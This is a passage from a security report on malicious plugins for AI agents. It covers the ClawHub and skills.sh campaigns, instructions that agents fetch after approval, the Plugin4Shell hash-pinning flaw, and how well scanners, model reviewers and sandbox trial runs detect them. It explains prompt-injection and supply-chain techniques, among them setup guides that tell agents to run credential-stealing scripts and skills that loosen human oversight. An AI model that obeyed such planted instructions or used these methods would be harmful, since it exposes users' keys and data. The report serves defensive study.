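Guo and colleagues generated 3,214 more malicious skills in the laboratory to cover attacks not found in the wild. They kept only those that passed a test with a real agent. But a skill that attacked through instructions alone also passed if the agent recognised the attack and refused, so its inclusion doesn't show that the attack would succeed.

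The table compares attacks found in marketplaces with attacks known, in the work discussed so far, only from experiments.

| Attack | Where researchers have observed it | Who is deceived |
|---|---|---|
| False prerequisite | Hundreds of ClawHub skills | The user, and the model if it runs the installation |
| Harmful code inside a working tool | A handful of skills in several marketplaces | Both |
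| Instruction to copy emails to an attacker | One skill in the January snapshot | The user, while the model obeys |
| New purpose or identity for the agent | A few ClawHub skills | The model |
| Paid referrals presented as advice | One ClawHub skill | Both |
| Harm that waits for a codeword | Two skills in the January snapshot, with no reported activation | Both, if activated |
| Descriptions optimised to fill a model's shortlist | Experiments | The model |
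| A lookalike tool on a second connected server | Experiments | The model, and the user if it doesn't ask |
| Plausible false data in a return | Experiments | Both |

Attackers have used cruder versions of some of these experimental methods on people. They used misspelt names for the same purpose as lookalike tools, and published hundreds of near-identical skills that could crowd a person's search results. ClawHavoc supports Jawad and Brunel's assumption that one attacker can publish a few hundred tools, since hightower6eu alone did so in the first mass release.

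An attack's absence from these collections is weak evidence that it isn't happening. Liu and colleagues excluded MCP servers, so a poisoned tool description or a lookalike server could not have appeared in their results. They tested for stolen credentials, hidden code and unexpected connections, so a plugin that only returned false data would have passed.

Liu and colleagues make the reverse mistake of citing a demonstration as a real-world incident. In that demonstration, in December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato showed that a skill advertised as a GIF maker could install ransomware. *Agent Skills in the Wild* correctly describes it as a demonstration.

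Attackers prefer simple methods, probably because a false prerequisite takes little skill to write and works whichever model the victim uses, as long as the victim follows the instructions. An attack on the model itself has to work on that particular model, and the best models now resist the familiar attacks. If marketplaces become good at catching false prerequisites, attackers will have more reason to try something like money-radar, which contains no malware for a scanner to find.

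## Vetting plugins before they are listed

A marketplace has its best chance of stopping a malicious plugin before anyone installs it. Vetting ranges from a quick search for suspicious words to an expert reading every file. Nearly all the evidence concerns skills, because reviewers can read a skill in full, which they often can't do with an MCP server. Any verdict applies only to the version they examined.

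### Searching for suspicious patterns

The scanners that need the least computing power compare a plugin's files with a list of rules, such as "downloads a program and runs it" or "reads a password file". *SKILLLITE* timed Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner at about 0.1 seconds per skill in its rules-only mode. Rules work best on attacks written in code. *SkillsMetric* (2026) planted 16 types of attack in skills and found that the ones in code set off several of its checks, while those that relied on the meaning of an instruction produced a weak signal or none.

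Rules also flag harmless skills because they don't account for a skill's purpose. A deployment tool has good reason to read keys, and a security tool will mention malware. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), two general-purpose scanners raised nearly twice as many alerts on the average harmless skill as on the average malicious one. Cisco's scanner did better, detecting 73 of 80 malicious skills, but it also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. In *SkillGate*, two other scanners at their best rules-only settings flagged 17.4% and 50.4% of 1,500 harmless skills.

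A scanner can avoid false alarms by flagging very little. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found that scanners with low false-positive rates can detect very few malicious skills. VirusTotal showed the same pattern in tests by Guo and colleagues, wrongly flagging 4 of 4,000 harmless skills and detecting 21.6% of the malicious ones.

VirusTotal, however, detected 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills in that collection. Most of them came from a few campaigns that security companies had already reported, so its antivirus engines could probably already recognise the malware. A marketplace that tests scanners only on past incidents will overrate those that recognise old attacks. The choice of test set also matters for Cisco's rules, which, according to *SKILLLITE*, detected only 7% of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed.

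### Review by a language model

A language model can check whether an action fits a skill's advertised task, so it can detect attacks that contain no suspicious code. Guo and colleagues compared 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Most of the malicious skills were generated in the laboratory. Four of the configurations show how much a model improves detection and how many false alarms it adds.

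| Scanner | Detects attacks in code | Detects attacks in instructions alone | Flags harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 9.6% |
| Cisco, with a model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 15.5% |
| Sentry, rules and a model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 23.4% |

Adding a model to Cisco's scanner more than quadrupled its detection of attacks in instructions and nearly quadrupled its false alarms. The hardest attacks to detect were instructions to slip biased or false content into the agent's answers, as the money-radar skill did with its referral links. Cisco's scanner with a model detected 32.1% of these, and AI-Infra-Guard detected 35.8%. Legitimate skills also include instructions about the agent's role and the content of its answers, so the reviewer has to judge whether those instructions serve the advertised task.

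Results also depend on how a scanner uses its model. *SkillGate* tested a scanner that sent every file to GPT-5.4-mini but detected only 18% of malicious files. The paper's own detector used the same model and detected about 59 percentage points more. *SkillGate* attributes the other scanner's low detection rate to its design, which let a cautious set of rules limit the model's verdict.

Results also depend on what the model is asked. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) looked for instructions that loosen human oversight, such as telling an agent to act without confirmation. Two scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA missed most of these, even when they used a model. Between 23% and 29% of their flags (13% for Cisco's scanner with a model) fell on instructions that tightened oversight. Such instructions can share most of their words with an attack, as in "never upload the password file".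 Asking the same model specifically about oversight, instead of whether the skill was malicious, raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to 0.65, compared with 0.36 for the best scanner configuration.

### Finding the passages worth reading

An attacker can hide one harmful sentence in the ordinary documentation of a long skill. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) used a very small model to find the passages most likely to influence an agent, then had a stronger model judge only those. They reasoned that a hostile instruction can't work unless the model reading it attends to it.

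Attention here means the numerical weights that determine how much each token affects the model's processing of other tokens. The score for a passage $s$ is

$$A(s) = \sum_{i \in s} \bar{a}_i$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the average attention that token $i$ of the passage receives from the tokens at the end of the prompt. The average covers the last four layers of the model and all the attention heads in them, which are units that each compute their own set of weights. The five passages with the highest scores go to the stronger model, and the skill gets a flag if any of them looks malicious enough.

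The researchers ran this on 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and Skills.sh. The stronger model cost an estimated $34, compared with $76 to have it read every skill in full. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 skills that one or both methods had flagged. They judged 131 to be malicious, including 82 that hid the attack behind an apparently useful function. One of those posed as a secure backup for credentials and uploaded private keys. Another 80 of the flagged skills were offensive security tools, and 27 were false alarms. The reviewers couldn't agree on the remaining 121.

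The attention method flagged 68 of the 82 hidden attacks, while the full reading flagged 37. The paper reports 83% precision, but that figure excludes the security tools and the 121 disputed skills. If all the disputed skills were harmless, precision would be 47%.

Nobody knows how many malicious skills both methods missed. In a laboratory test with only 21 malicious skills, the top five passages included the planted instruction 86% of the time, but the stronger model flagged 52% of the skills. The method also largely ignores scripts outside the main instruction file, so it can't replace a scan of the code.

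### Comparing stated purpose with behaviour

Uploading files is normal for a backup tool and alarming for a calculator. Some scanners therefore work out what a plugin should need to do and compare this with what its code can do. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillProbe*, a different group from the one behind MalSkillBench, write $D(s)$ for the set of capabilities that a skill's documentation declares and $C(s)$ for the set in its code. Each capability is a pair

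$$c = \langle \text{resource}, \text{access} \rangle$$

such as ⟨SSH key, read⟩. If the analyst's data plugin declares only that it downloads public datasets, code that reads her SSH key falls in $C(s)$ but not in $D(s)$, and a reviewer should ask why.

Undeclared capabilities don't prove malice, because many honest publishers describe their plugins badly. More than 90% of the popular ClawHub skills in SkillProbe's audit failed. A marketplace that rejected all of them would lose most of the plugins its users want, so it is better to use this kind of check to ask publishers for corrected descriptions than to decide which publishers are hostile.

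*SKILLLITE* adds a judgement about what the task requires. Ordinary software first collects suspicious behaviour from every file. A language model small enough for a marketplace to run on its own computers then infers the skill's purpose and decides whether that purpose explains the behaviour. On the 157 confirmed malicious skills and 299 harmless ones, this method detected 73.7% of the malicious skills and flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones, taking about 19 seconds per skill. AI-Infra-Guard, running on the same model, detected 87.3% of the malicious skills but flagged 16.7% of the harmless ones and took 94 seconds per skill. Removing the step that infers the skill's purpose reduced *SKILLLITE*'s detection rate on another benchmark from 96% to 29%.

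The weakness of this approach is that the publisher writes the stated purpose. A malicious backup tool that copies a user's files to its publisher's server may match its description exactly. *SKILLLITE* mainly missed attacks whose harmful behaviour seemed to fit the advertised function.

Checking plugins one at a time also misses harmful combinations. A skill that reads private notes and a skill that posts text to a website may each be harmless alone, but together they give an attacker a way to publish the notes. SkillProbe includes a stage that checks for such pairs, though a marketplace can't know which plugins each user will install together.

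### Reading the surrounding repository

Many skills belong to larger software projects, and scanners usually examine them without the rest of the project. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, March 2026) tested how much difference this makes. The study collected 238,180 skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. The marketplaces' own scanners had labelled as suspicious 46.8% of the skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory.

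The scanners disagreed even about the same skills, so these large differences don't necessarily mean that ClawHub was far more dangerous. Five of the scanners examined the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh, and at least one scanner flagged 8,402. Of these, 6,032 had a flag from only one scanner, and 33 had flags from all five. A marketplace would have removed 31% of the 27,111 skills if it acted on any flag, but only 0.12% if it required all five scanners to agree.

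Published results for the same scanner can seem inconsistent. VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had examined, but only 0.1% of the harmless skills in MalSkillBench. The two studies may have used different VirusTotal services or different thresholds for flagging a skill. An operator who buys a scanner based on published results should check which settings produced them.

Holzbauer and colleagues then used a model to compare skills that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 reviewer had flagged with the projects they belonged to. The model was given extracts from the skill, the project's introductory file and up to three code files. Of the 2,887 skills compared, 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious. The check cost about one cent per skill, or a fifth of a cent when the model could reuse text it had already processed.

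The reduction is impressive, but the 0.52% comes from a sample of skills with two flags, so it does not measure the share of all skills that are malicious. The sample also left out ClawHub, which had the most flags, because its skills had no linked GitHub project. A skill counted as "suspicious" only if it matched its project, and that project looked suspicious and was not a security tool. Another part of the analysis gave 121 skills low scores because they fitted their projects poorly or the projects were immature, but a low score alone did not make a skill suspicious.

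To check the results, two people reviewed 20 projects chosen at random. Two of the projects had disappeared, and both reviewers judged the other 18 harmless. This supports the view that most flags were false alarms, though with a sample of 18, the true malicious share could still be as high as about 15%. The check did not test whether the method would wrongly clear a known malicious skill. An attacker can write a convincing project around a malicious skill, or take over an honest project and inherit its history.

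### Trial runs in a sandbox

Another approach is to run the plugin and watch what it does. The idea is older than agents. *Beyond Maliciousness* describes a 2020 system called SkillExplorer that ran 30,801 skills for voice assistants, and an earlier one called Hulk that ran 48,332 browser extensions. A trial run needs a sandbox, an enclosed environment where the plugin can do no lasting damage.

*Cloak and Detonate* (2026) presents SkillDetonate, which tests a skill by giving it to a real agent inside a sandbox and recording the agent's activity at the operating-system level. If the agent tries to read a sensitive file, such as an SSH key, SkillDetonate returns a unique marker instead of the contents, then tracks that marker through other files, programs and the agent's own text. SkillDetonate's developers work at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, according to Help Net Security's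 *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*.

SkillDetonate labels a skill malicious if the behavior it records breaks either of two rules. Marked data must not reach an outside address that the operator hasn't approved, and the agent must not write outside permitted folders or run programs from untrusted sources after reading the skill. The markers mainly prevent false alarms. Without them, detection hardly changed, but the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%, because the system could no longer distinguish a skill that only read a key from one that also sent it out.

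Disguised malicious skills got past most of the install-time scanners tested. Disguising the skills had little effect on SkillDetonate's results, because its verdict depends on what a skill does. It detected 97% of attacks in a synthetic test set and 87% in a set of 622 real malicious skills.

The 2% false-positive rate comes from three false alarms in 150 tests, which used disguised and undisguised versions of a smaller number of harmless skills. Even if the tests were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.7%. The 622 real skills came from MalSkillBench, where two accounts had published most of the collection. The researchers kept only attacks they could reproduce on a single Linux machine, so the 87% figure doesn't cover attacks that need a Mac or deceive a person directly.

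Most of the missed attacks went undetected because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was nothing to record. A cautious agent is therefore poorly suited to testing skills, because an attack that fails on it may still work on a less cautious one. Other attacks failed because they needed an account or server that the sandbox didn't have. A skill can also try to detect that it is being tested and do nothing malicious until the test ends.

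Some attacks, such as a data plugin that returns false figures, would break neither rule even if they ran. A tester would need to know the correct figures to catch that plugin.

A trial run takes about 153 seconds per skill. Guo and colleagues report that new submissions on major platforms have risen above 500 a day. One machine could test 500 skills in about 21 hours, so it is practical for a marketplace to test every new skill. Testing an existing catalogue of 98,380 skills would take one machine about 174 days, though an operator could divide the work among many machines.

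### When most flags are wrong

A detector with a false-positive rate of 2% can still be wrong nearly every time it raises a flag. If a detector catches a share $d$ of malicious skills, wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, and a share $p$ of all skills are malicious, then the probability that a flagged skill is malicious is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}$$

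Suppose a marketplace uses SkillDetonate's rates, $d = 0.87$ and $f = 0.02$, on a catalogue like the snapshot in which Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. The other 98,223 count as harmless, which gives

$$\frac{0.87 \times 157}{0.87 \times 157 + 0.02 \times 98{,}223} = \frac{136.6}{136.6 + 1{,}964.5} \approx 6.5\%$$

In Koi's first audit of ClawHub, 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious. The same detector would then give

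$$\frac{0.87 \times 341}{0.87 \times 341 + 0.02 \times 2{,}516} = \frac{296.7}{296.7 + 50.3} \approx 85.5\%$$

| | 157 malicious among 98,380 | 341 malicious among 2,857 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills flagged | 137 | 297 |
| Malicious skills missed | 20 | 44 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 1,964 | 50 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 6.5% | 85.5% |

The figure of 157 malicious skills is a lower bound. As *Beyond Maliciousness* points out, Liu and colleagues ran only the 4.4% of skills that an earlier scan had selected. Adding the roughly 80 malicious skills they probably missed in that group would raise the chance that a flag is right to 9.5%. The other 95.6% of skills, which nobody ran, may contain more.

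The false-positive rate is the larger uncertainty. In the larger catalogue, about 26% of flags would be correct at a rate of 0.4%, but only 2.4% at a rate of 5.7%. Reducing false positives would also help much more than detecting more malicious skills. At a false-positive rate of 2%, 6.5% of flags would be correct. Halving that rate would raise the figure to 12.2%, while catching every malicious skill would raise it only to 7.4%.

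The model-based scanners look much worse by this measure. At the rates measured in MalSkillBench, Sentry's scanner would catch nearly all of the 157 malicious skills but also flag about 23,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the skills it flagged would be malicious.

### What human reviewers can do

At the lower prevalence, reviewers would have to check about 2,100 flagged skills, of which 137 would be malicious. At 15 minutes each, the checks would take about 525 hours. A marketplace that removed every flagged skill automatically would save that time, but it would also remove nearly 2,000 harmless skills. During a campaign like ClawHavoc, most flags would be right, so blocking flagged skills until someone has looked at them would be easier to justify.

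An operator can't directly observe the current prevalence of malicious skills, but can track how many flags reviewers confirm. Reviewers who see only flagged skills won't learn what the detector missed, so they should also check a random sample of the rest. They also need evidence for each flag, because a record that a skill read a certain file and sent its contents to a certain address takes far less time to check than a bare risk score.

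Human reviewers bring knowledge that scanners lack, such as whether a brand really published a plugin, but their verdicts are not always reliable. In the study by Etteib and colleagues, the two reviewers had three and five years of experience in computer security and read each skill in full, but still couldn't settle a third of the cases. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as malicious, especially for tools that security professionals use to attack systems with permission. A marketplace can reduce such disputes by stating in advance what it forbids.

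### What got through on ClawHub

ClawHub added automated screening after the first ClawHavoc reports in February 2026. It used VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan, and blocked downloads of skills they flagged as malicious. By June, according to *After the Party* (2026), 61,990 listings had verdicts from three scanners: VirusTotal, a static-analysis tool and a language model.

Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Two were the skills that repeated ClawHavoc's false prerequisite. By mid-May, one of these had a "Pass" verdict and the other had no verdict. A third skill delivered malware from a server that earlier campaigns had used. The security company JFrog had exposed this skill in March, but VirusTotal marked it clean and users could still download it in mid-May. The other two were money-radar and letssendit, which made money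 through the agent's advice and transactions.

Missing the first three was more embarrassing, because they resembled attacks that ClawHub already knew about. Searching new listings for the old campaign's wording and server addresses might have found them. To catch money-radar and letssendit, someone would have had to ask who profited from the agent's behaviour, which is harder for a malware scanner to determine.

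The five examples show that a "Pass" is weak evidence of safety. They are not enough to judge how well the screening worked overall, because Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined or how many ClawHub had blocked. ClawHub deleted the skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them, and on June 1 it announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

### When the reviewer is also a model

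A marketplace that uses a language model as a reviewer relies on the same kind of system it is trying to protect. The reviewer has to read hostile text to judge it, and that text may contain instructions meant for the reviewer. SkillProbe acknowledges that its auditing agents can become targets. Even without such instructions, a false prerequisite that looks like routine setup to an agent may also look routine to a reviewer trained on similar text.

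A second safeguard adds little protection if it fails on the same attacks as the first. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of malicious plugins and an agent obeys 10% of hostile instructions. If their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the agent obeys the instructions in exactly the plugins that the reviewer misses, 10% get through, the same as with no reviewer.

Benchmarks may understate this overlap. Guo and colleagues used a language model to choose which of their generated instruction-only attacks to keep. An attack subtle enough to fool that model would have been discarded, so the reported detection rates of model-based scanners may be too high.

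Unlike the agent, the reviewer has no task to finish for a user, and the marketplace can withhold tools from it, so the worst a hostile skill can do is obtain a false "safe" verdict. SkillDetonate bases its verdict on recorded file and network activity, so a skill can't change the verdict just by claiming to be safe. But a model still runs the skill during the test, and hostile text can persuade that model to stop before the harmful step.

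A reviewer model from a different developer than the agent's model may share fewer of its errors, though marketplaces serve agents built on many models. Changing what the reviewer reads can also help. In the marketplace scan by Etteib and colleagues, the same model found 50 malicious skills only when it read selected passages and another 22 only when it read the whole text.

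## Plugins that change after approval

An agent may run a plugin months after a reviewer examined it. If the analyst's data plugin passed review in March, that approval is weak evidence that the code she runs in June is safe, unless something guarantees that the code hasn't changed. Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a plugin that becomes malicious after it is approved.

A plugin can change after approval in four ways. The publisher can release a new version. The plugin's own files can stay the same while the instructions they fetch from the web change. Someone else can take over the publisher's account or name. And a host can request the reviewed version but install a different one without detecting the difference.

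### New versions from the same publisher

An early case was postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email through the service Postmark. Koi reported in September 2025 that the server's publisher, who had no connection with Postmark, had released 15 ordinary versions before adding one line of code that sent the publisher a hidden copy of every email. The server otherwise worked as before, so users had little reason to inspect it again.

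A larger campaign took place in July 2026 on skills.sh, a marketplace owned by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs it almost day by day. On July 2, an attacker named karli-paperclip on GitHub copied the whole project behind Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a new GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai (the real one is paperclipai). By July 5, skills.sh listed the copied skills, which were still identical to the originals, and one already showed 2,264 installs.

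On July 11, the attacker added the same setup guide to seven places in the project. The guide instructed agents to download a script, run it and delete it, and described this as part of the only supported way to install Paperclip. The script searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, then sent the attacker what it found. That day the skills reached eighth place on the marketplace's trending list, with 46,600 installs across six skills.

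By August 2, the total had passed 1.7 million installs, but Zenity Labs does not know how many people the attack affected. The marketplace counts installs rather than users, and the total combines several skills that shared a project and referred to one another. An installed skill also did harm only if the agent followed the setup guide.

To hide the change, the attacker left a legitimate task description in the main file of each skill and put the harmful command in a second document, which the agent would open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some skills did not contain the command but sent the agent to the skill that did. Five days before changing the skills, the attacker had also put malicious code elsewhere in the copied project, which a check of the skill files alone would have missed.

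Researchers at Zenity found the skills on August 1 while testing a large batch for a conference talk. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but people who had installed the skills still had to delete them by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

### Instructions that a plugin fetches later

In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed that a skill can change its behaviour without a new version. AIR presented its skill, brand-landingpage, as a way to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) found no malicious line in the public file. The opening steps told the agent to treat the Stitch documentation as "the ground truth", install whatever was missing, and leave out technical details when talking to the user. The documentation link at the end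 of the file led to a site owned by AIR, not Google.

According to *Fake-Skill umgeht Scanner*, the address at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation. AIR replaced the page only after many people had installed the skill. AIR could then have instructed their agents to download and run anything, but in the demonstration it collected only the user's email address.

AIR reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into skills.sh. The firm also proposed it for a collection of 156 skills that about 36,000 users had starred on GitHub. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the maintainers accepted it within days. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) gives AIR's estimate that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on company accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed that number, and AIR sells protection against this kind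 of attack. The skill itself is easier to verify, since Hoppe could still read it on GitHub on September 23.

Hoppe points out that a careful author would write each of these instructions for a new and changing tool. A marketplace that banned them would reject many honest skills. It could still have caught this one on the first day by checking whether the domain belonged to the company it appeared to represent. That check takes minutes and doesn't require anyone to guess what the page will contain next month.

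Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration attack that this check would not help against. Researchers at Mozilla wrote a project with normal setup instructions and a Python package that failed on first use. The error message told the agent to run a setup command, which looked up a text record in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and ran whatever the record contained. A reviewer would find neither malicious code nor a suspicious web page. The researchers recommend that agents show users what a command will execute, not just the text of the command.

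Snyk lists external URLs that control an agent's behaviour as a medium-severity risk. A marketplace could require publishers to include the material from those URLs in the plugin, where a reviewer can read it and any change needs a new version. However, the included documentation goes out of date, which is the legitimate reason for linking to it. An MCP server on the publisher's own machines can't follow this rule because the marketplace has no access to the program.

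### Stolen accounts and abandoned names

The clearest documented takeover involves an extension for the code editor VS Code. Pillar Security reports that an attacking AI agent broke into the automated system that builds Trivy, Aqua Security's security scanner, and stole marketplace credentials. It then published a malicious extension that silently started every major coding agent on the user's computer with the loosest permissions and told it to collect SSH keys. An editor extension isn't quite a plugin for a model, but an attacker who stole a plugin publisher's credentials would be able to use them in the same way.

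The evidence for skills is harder to interpret. In *SkillJacking*, AIR claims to have found 925 skills in active use that were hijacked from their original maintainers and reached 134,000 agents. Help Net Security repeats these figures in *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), but does not explain who hijacked the skills or what they did with them, and describes the research as a demonstration. To support its conclusion that takeovers "happen at scale", AIR would need to name at least a few cases in which an attacker used a hijacked skill to harm someone.

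CraftedSignal (2026) describes how an attacker could take over a skill that a marketplace lists by its GitHub address. The original owner renames the account, which frees the old name. An attacker registers that name and creates a project at the old address. The marketplace's link then leads to the attacker's code. Researchers found 121 skills in seven projects that were vulnerable to this attack. A marketplace can prevent it by recording a permanent account identifier along with the name, and by suspending the listing if the two no longer match.

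Even an unchanged account can publish something its owner never approved. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarises a case from the security company Mandiant in which an attacker poisoned a package under a software firm's own name. The attacker had started by hijacking a session with the firm's coding assistant, which then recommended another malicious package. A check of the publisher's identity would have passed because the name belonged to the firm.

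### Pins that nobody checked

Pinning fixes an installation to one exact version. It relies on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file or a set of files. If a reviewer approves content $x$, the marketplace records

$$h = H(x)$$

where $H$ is the hash function. Before a host runs some content $x'$, it calculates the hash again and continues only if $H(x') = h$. Changing a single character changes the hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a different plugin with the same one.

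In September 2026, AIR published a flaw called Plugin4Shell in four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Their marketplaces pin plugins to a commit, a snapshot of a project in the version-control program git, which identifies each snapshot by a 40-character hash. The agents used this hash to request a version but did not check which version they received. The Next Web's *A single git trick beat the safety lock* (2026) explains how an attacker who controls a plugin's project could exploit this:

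1. The marketplace reviews a harmless commit and pins the plugin to its hash.
2. The attacker creates a branch, which is a named line of development, and gives it the 40-character hash as its name. The branch contains different code, and the attacker makes it the project's default.
3. The agent asks git for the hash. Git finds both a commit and a branch that match, and chooses the branch.
4. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports that it has installed the pinned commit.

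Gemini CLI had a slightly different fault. It fetched the right commit but then referred to it as `FETCH_HEAD`, git's label for whatever it has just fetched, so a default branch with that name could be used instead. The fix in all four agents is one line that compares the installed commit with the pinned one and stops if they differ.

People who already had a harmless plugin were also at risk, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default and repeat the same unchecked step each time. An attacker could submit a clean update, wait for the marketplace to move the pin to it, and then name a malicious branch after the new hash. Existing users would get the malicious code without clicking anything.

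The flaw was exploitable in fewer cases than the list of affected agents suggests. According to Help Net Security, GitHub refuses branch names that look like commit hashes, but Bitbucket and privately run git servers allow them. The attacker also had to control the plugin's project.

AIR told the four companies in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, replied that its platform blocks the imitation branches, but the researchers objected that Copilot also accepts projects hosted elsewhere. Google is retiring Gemini CLI without a fix and directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity. A marketplace can't fix the flaw on its own, because the host makes the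 final comparison on the user's machine.

### What each safeguard proves

Pinning leaves many risks uncovered even when it works, and other safeguards check different things about a plugin. The table lists what each safeguard establishes and a case it would not have prevented.

| Safeguard | What it establishes | A case it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the code | The host has the exact version that somebody reviewed | AIR's skill, whose file never changed |
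| Hash of the metadata | The model reads the same names, descriptions and schemas as before | postmark-mcp, where the change was in the code |
| Asking the user again | The user accepted a change that the host displayed | Any change the prompt leaves out |
| Signed release | Someone with the publisher's key approved these exact files | The skills.sh attacker, who could have signed the malicious version |
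| Verified name | The publisher controls a certain domain or account | The same attacker, who really did own the lookalike domain |
| Public log | Everyone can see the same history of releases | A malicious release that nobody examines |
| Waiting period | The release has been public for a set time | The skills.sh campaign, if the wait was a week |

A host should hash code and metadata separately, because either can change without the other. When an MCP server runs on the publisher's machines, the host can hash only the metadata. Molecule AI, which offers an agent platform, plans to store hashes of each tool's definition and refuse a connection if the hashes have changed. This would stop a publisher from adding a hostile instruction to an approved description, but it would not detect a change in what the program does if the description stayed the same.

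When a hash changes, the host can refuse to continue or ask the user whether to proceed. Skipping this step is dangerous even when the first approval was sound. Canyon Road lists a flaw from August 2025, known as MCPoison, in which an attacker could alter an MCP configuration after the user had approved it. The altered configuration then ran the attacker's commands every time the user opened the project.

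An approval prompt helps only if it shows the real change and appears before the change takes effect. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found failures of both kinds using symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Claude Code asked whether to edit a project's `settings.json`, although its reasoning included the fact that the file was a link to Claude's settings. Windsurf wrote its changes to disk before the accept and reject buttons appeared. Anthropic rejected the finding, arguing that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, but current versions of Claude Code follow such links to the real file. An update prompt that shows "description changed" without the old and new text would have a similar weakness.

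A publisher signs a release by using a secret key to produce a signature for the release's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature rules out changes by anyone who doesn't have the secret key. However, a malicious publisher can still sign a harmful release, and so can a thief who steals the key.

A related method records where a release came from. The Python index PyPI can accept packages from a publisher's automated workflow on GitHub, which avoids long-lived passwords. The skills.sh attacker used this route for the package paperclip-ai. The public source code looked harmless, but the workflow instead published a malicious file that the attacker had uploaded by hand. The record correctly showed which workflow had published the package, but to show that the package matched the public source, someone would have had to build that source and compare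 the hashes.

An attacker can also pass name verification with a name that resembles a trusted one. The skills.sh attacker registered the domain getpaperclipp.com, with a double "p", and would have passed a check that they controlled it. Island, a security company, describes another campaign that used the account Naveenkm007, one character away from the established developer Naveenkm07. To spot such an imitation, a user has to know the correct name, or the marketplace has to compare new names with those of well-known publishers. That comparison could have flagged getpaperclipai on July 5, when its skills were still harmless and a scan of their contents would have found nothing.

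A verified identity is more useful when software compares identities automatically. If the host records which account the analyst's data plugin came from, it can stop an update that comes from a different account. It could also show her which provider each of two identical-looking tools belongs to, which would reduce the risk of misbinding.

A public append-only log makes secret changes harder. Each time a publisher releases a version, the log adds an entry $e_n$ with its hash and calculates a new summary value from the entry and the previous value:

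$$L_n = H(L_{n-1}, e_n)$$

Altering an old entry would change every later value, so anyone who had saved one of those values could detect it. Web browsers already rely on similar logs for the certificates that identify websites. With a log for plugins, a publisher could notice a release she never made, and a host could refuse any version that isn't in the log, which would stop an attacker from sending special code to a single victim. But a log only records what happened, so if no one had examined the new setup guide on July 11, it would have appeared there as an ordinary release.

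### Waiting for others to find the problem

A waiting period gives researchers and scanners time to examine a release before it reaches most users, but the benefit depends on who is examining releases. The skills.sh attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, where researchers identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days, so a one-week wait would still have left users exposed for 15 days.

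The host also has to learn of the discovery. Both PyPI packages recorded downloads until July 26, 13 days after one of them was discovered, though some of those downloads may have come from researchers or automated copying. A host that waited a day and then installed the package without checking for warnings would have gained nothing by waiting.

Waiting has a price, because it delays repairs too. In a simple model, suppose that a marketplace finds and removes malicious releases after $T$ days, and that users wait $w$ days before installing anything new. Let $m$ be the average daily harm from malicious releases if users install them at once, and $f$ the average daily harm from flaws that a new release would have fixed. For waits no longer than $T$, the net benefit is

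$$w(m - f)$$

Users should wait the full $T$ days if $m$ is larger than $f$, and not wait at all if it is smaller. Waiting beyond $T$ only delays repairs, since the marketplace has already removed the malicious release. Real detection times vary, so the best wait would be less clear-cut, but the model shows why a marketplace that finds problems in hours can ask for a much shorter delay than one that takes weeks.

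Nobody has good figures for $m$ and $f$. Li and Gao found far more MCP servers with exploitable vulnerabilities than with suspicious descriptions, which suggests that delaying fixes could do real harm. But their counts don't show how often attackers exploit those vulnerabilities or how many servers contain deliberately harmful code.

The same trade-off applies to pins and to blocked updates. When Amazon fixed one of the flaws Wiz found, most users received the fix automatically, but those whose network settings blocked updates had to install it themselves. Trent advises people to turn off automatic updates where the host doesn't properly verify what it installs. That is reasonable for an unpatched copy of Copilot, as long as someone checks for the fix.

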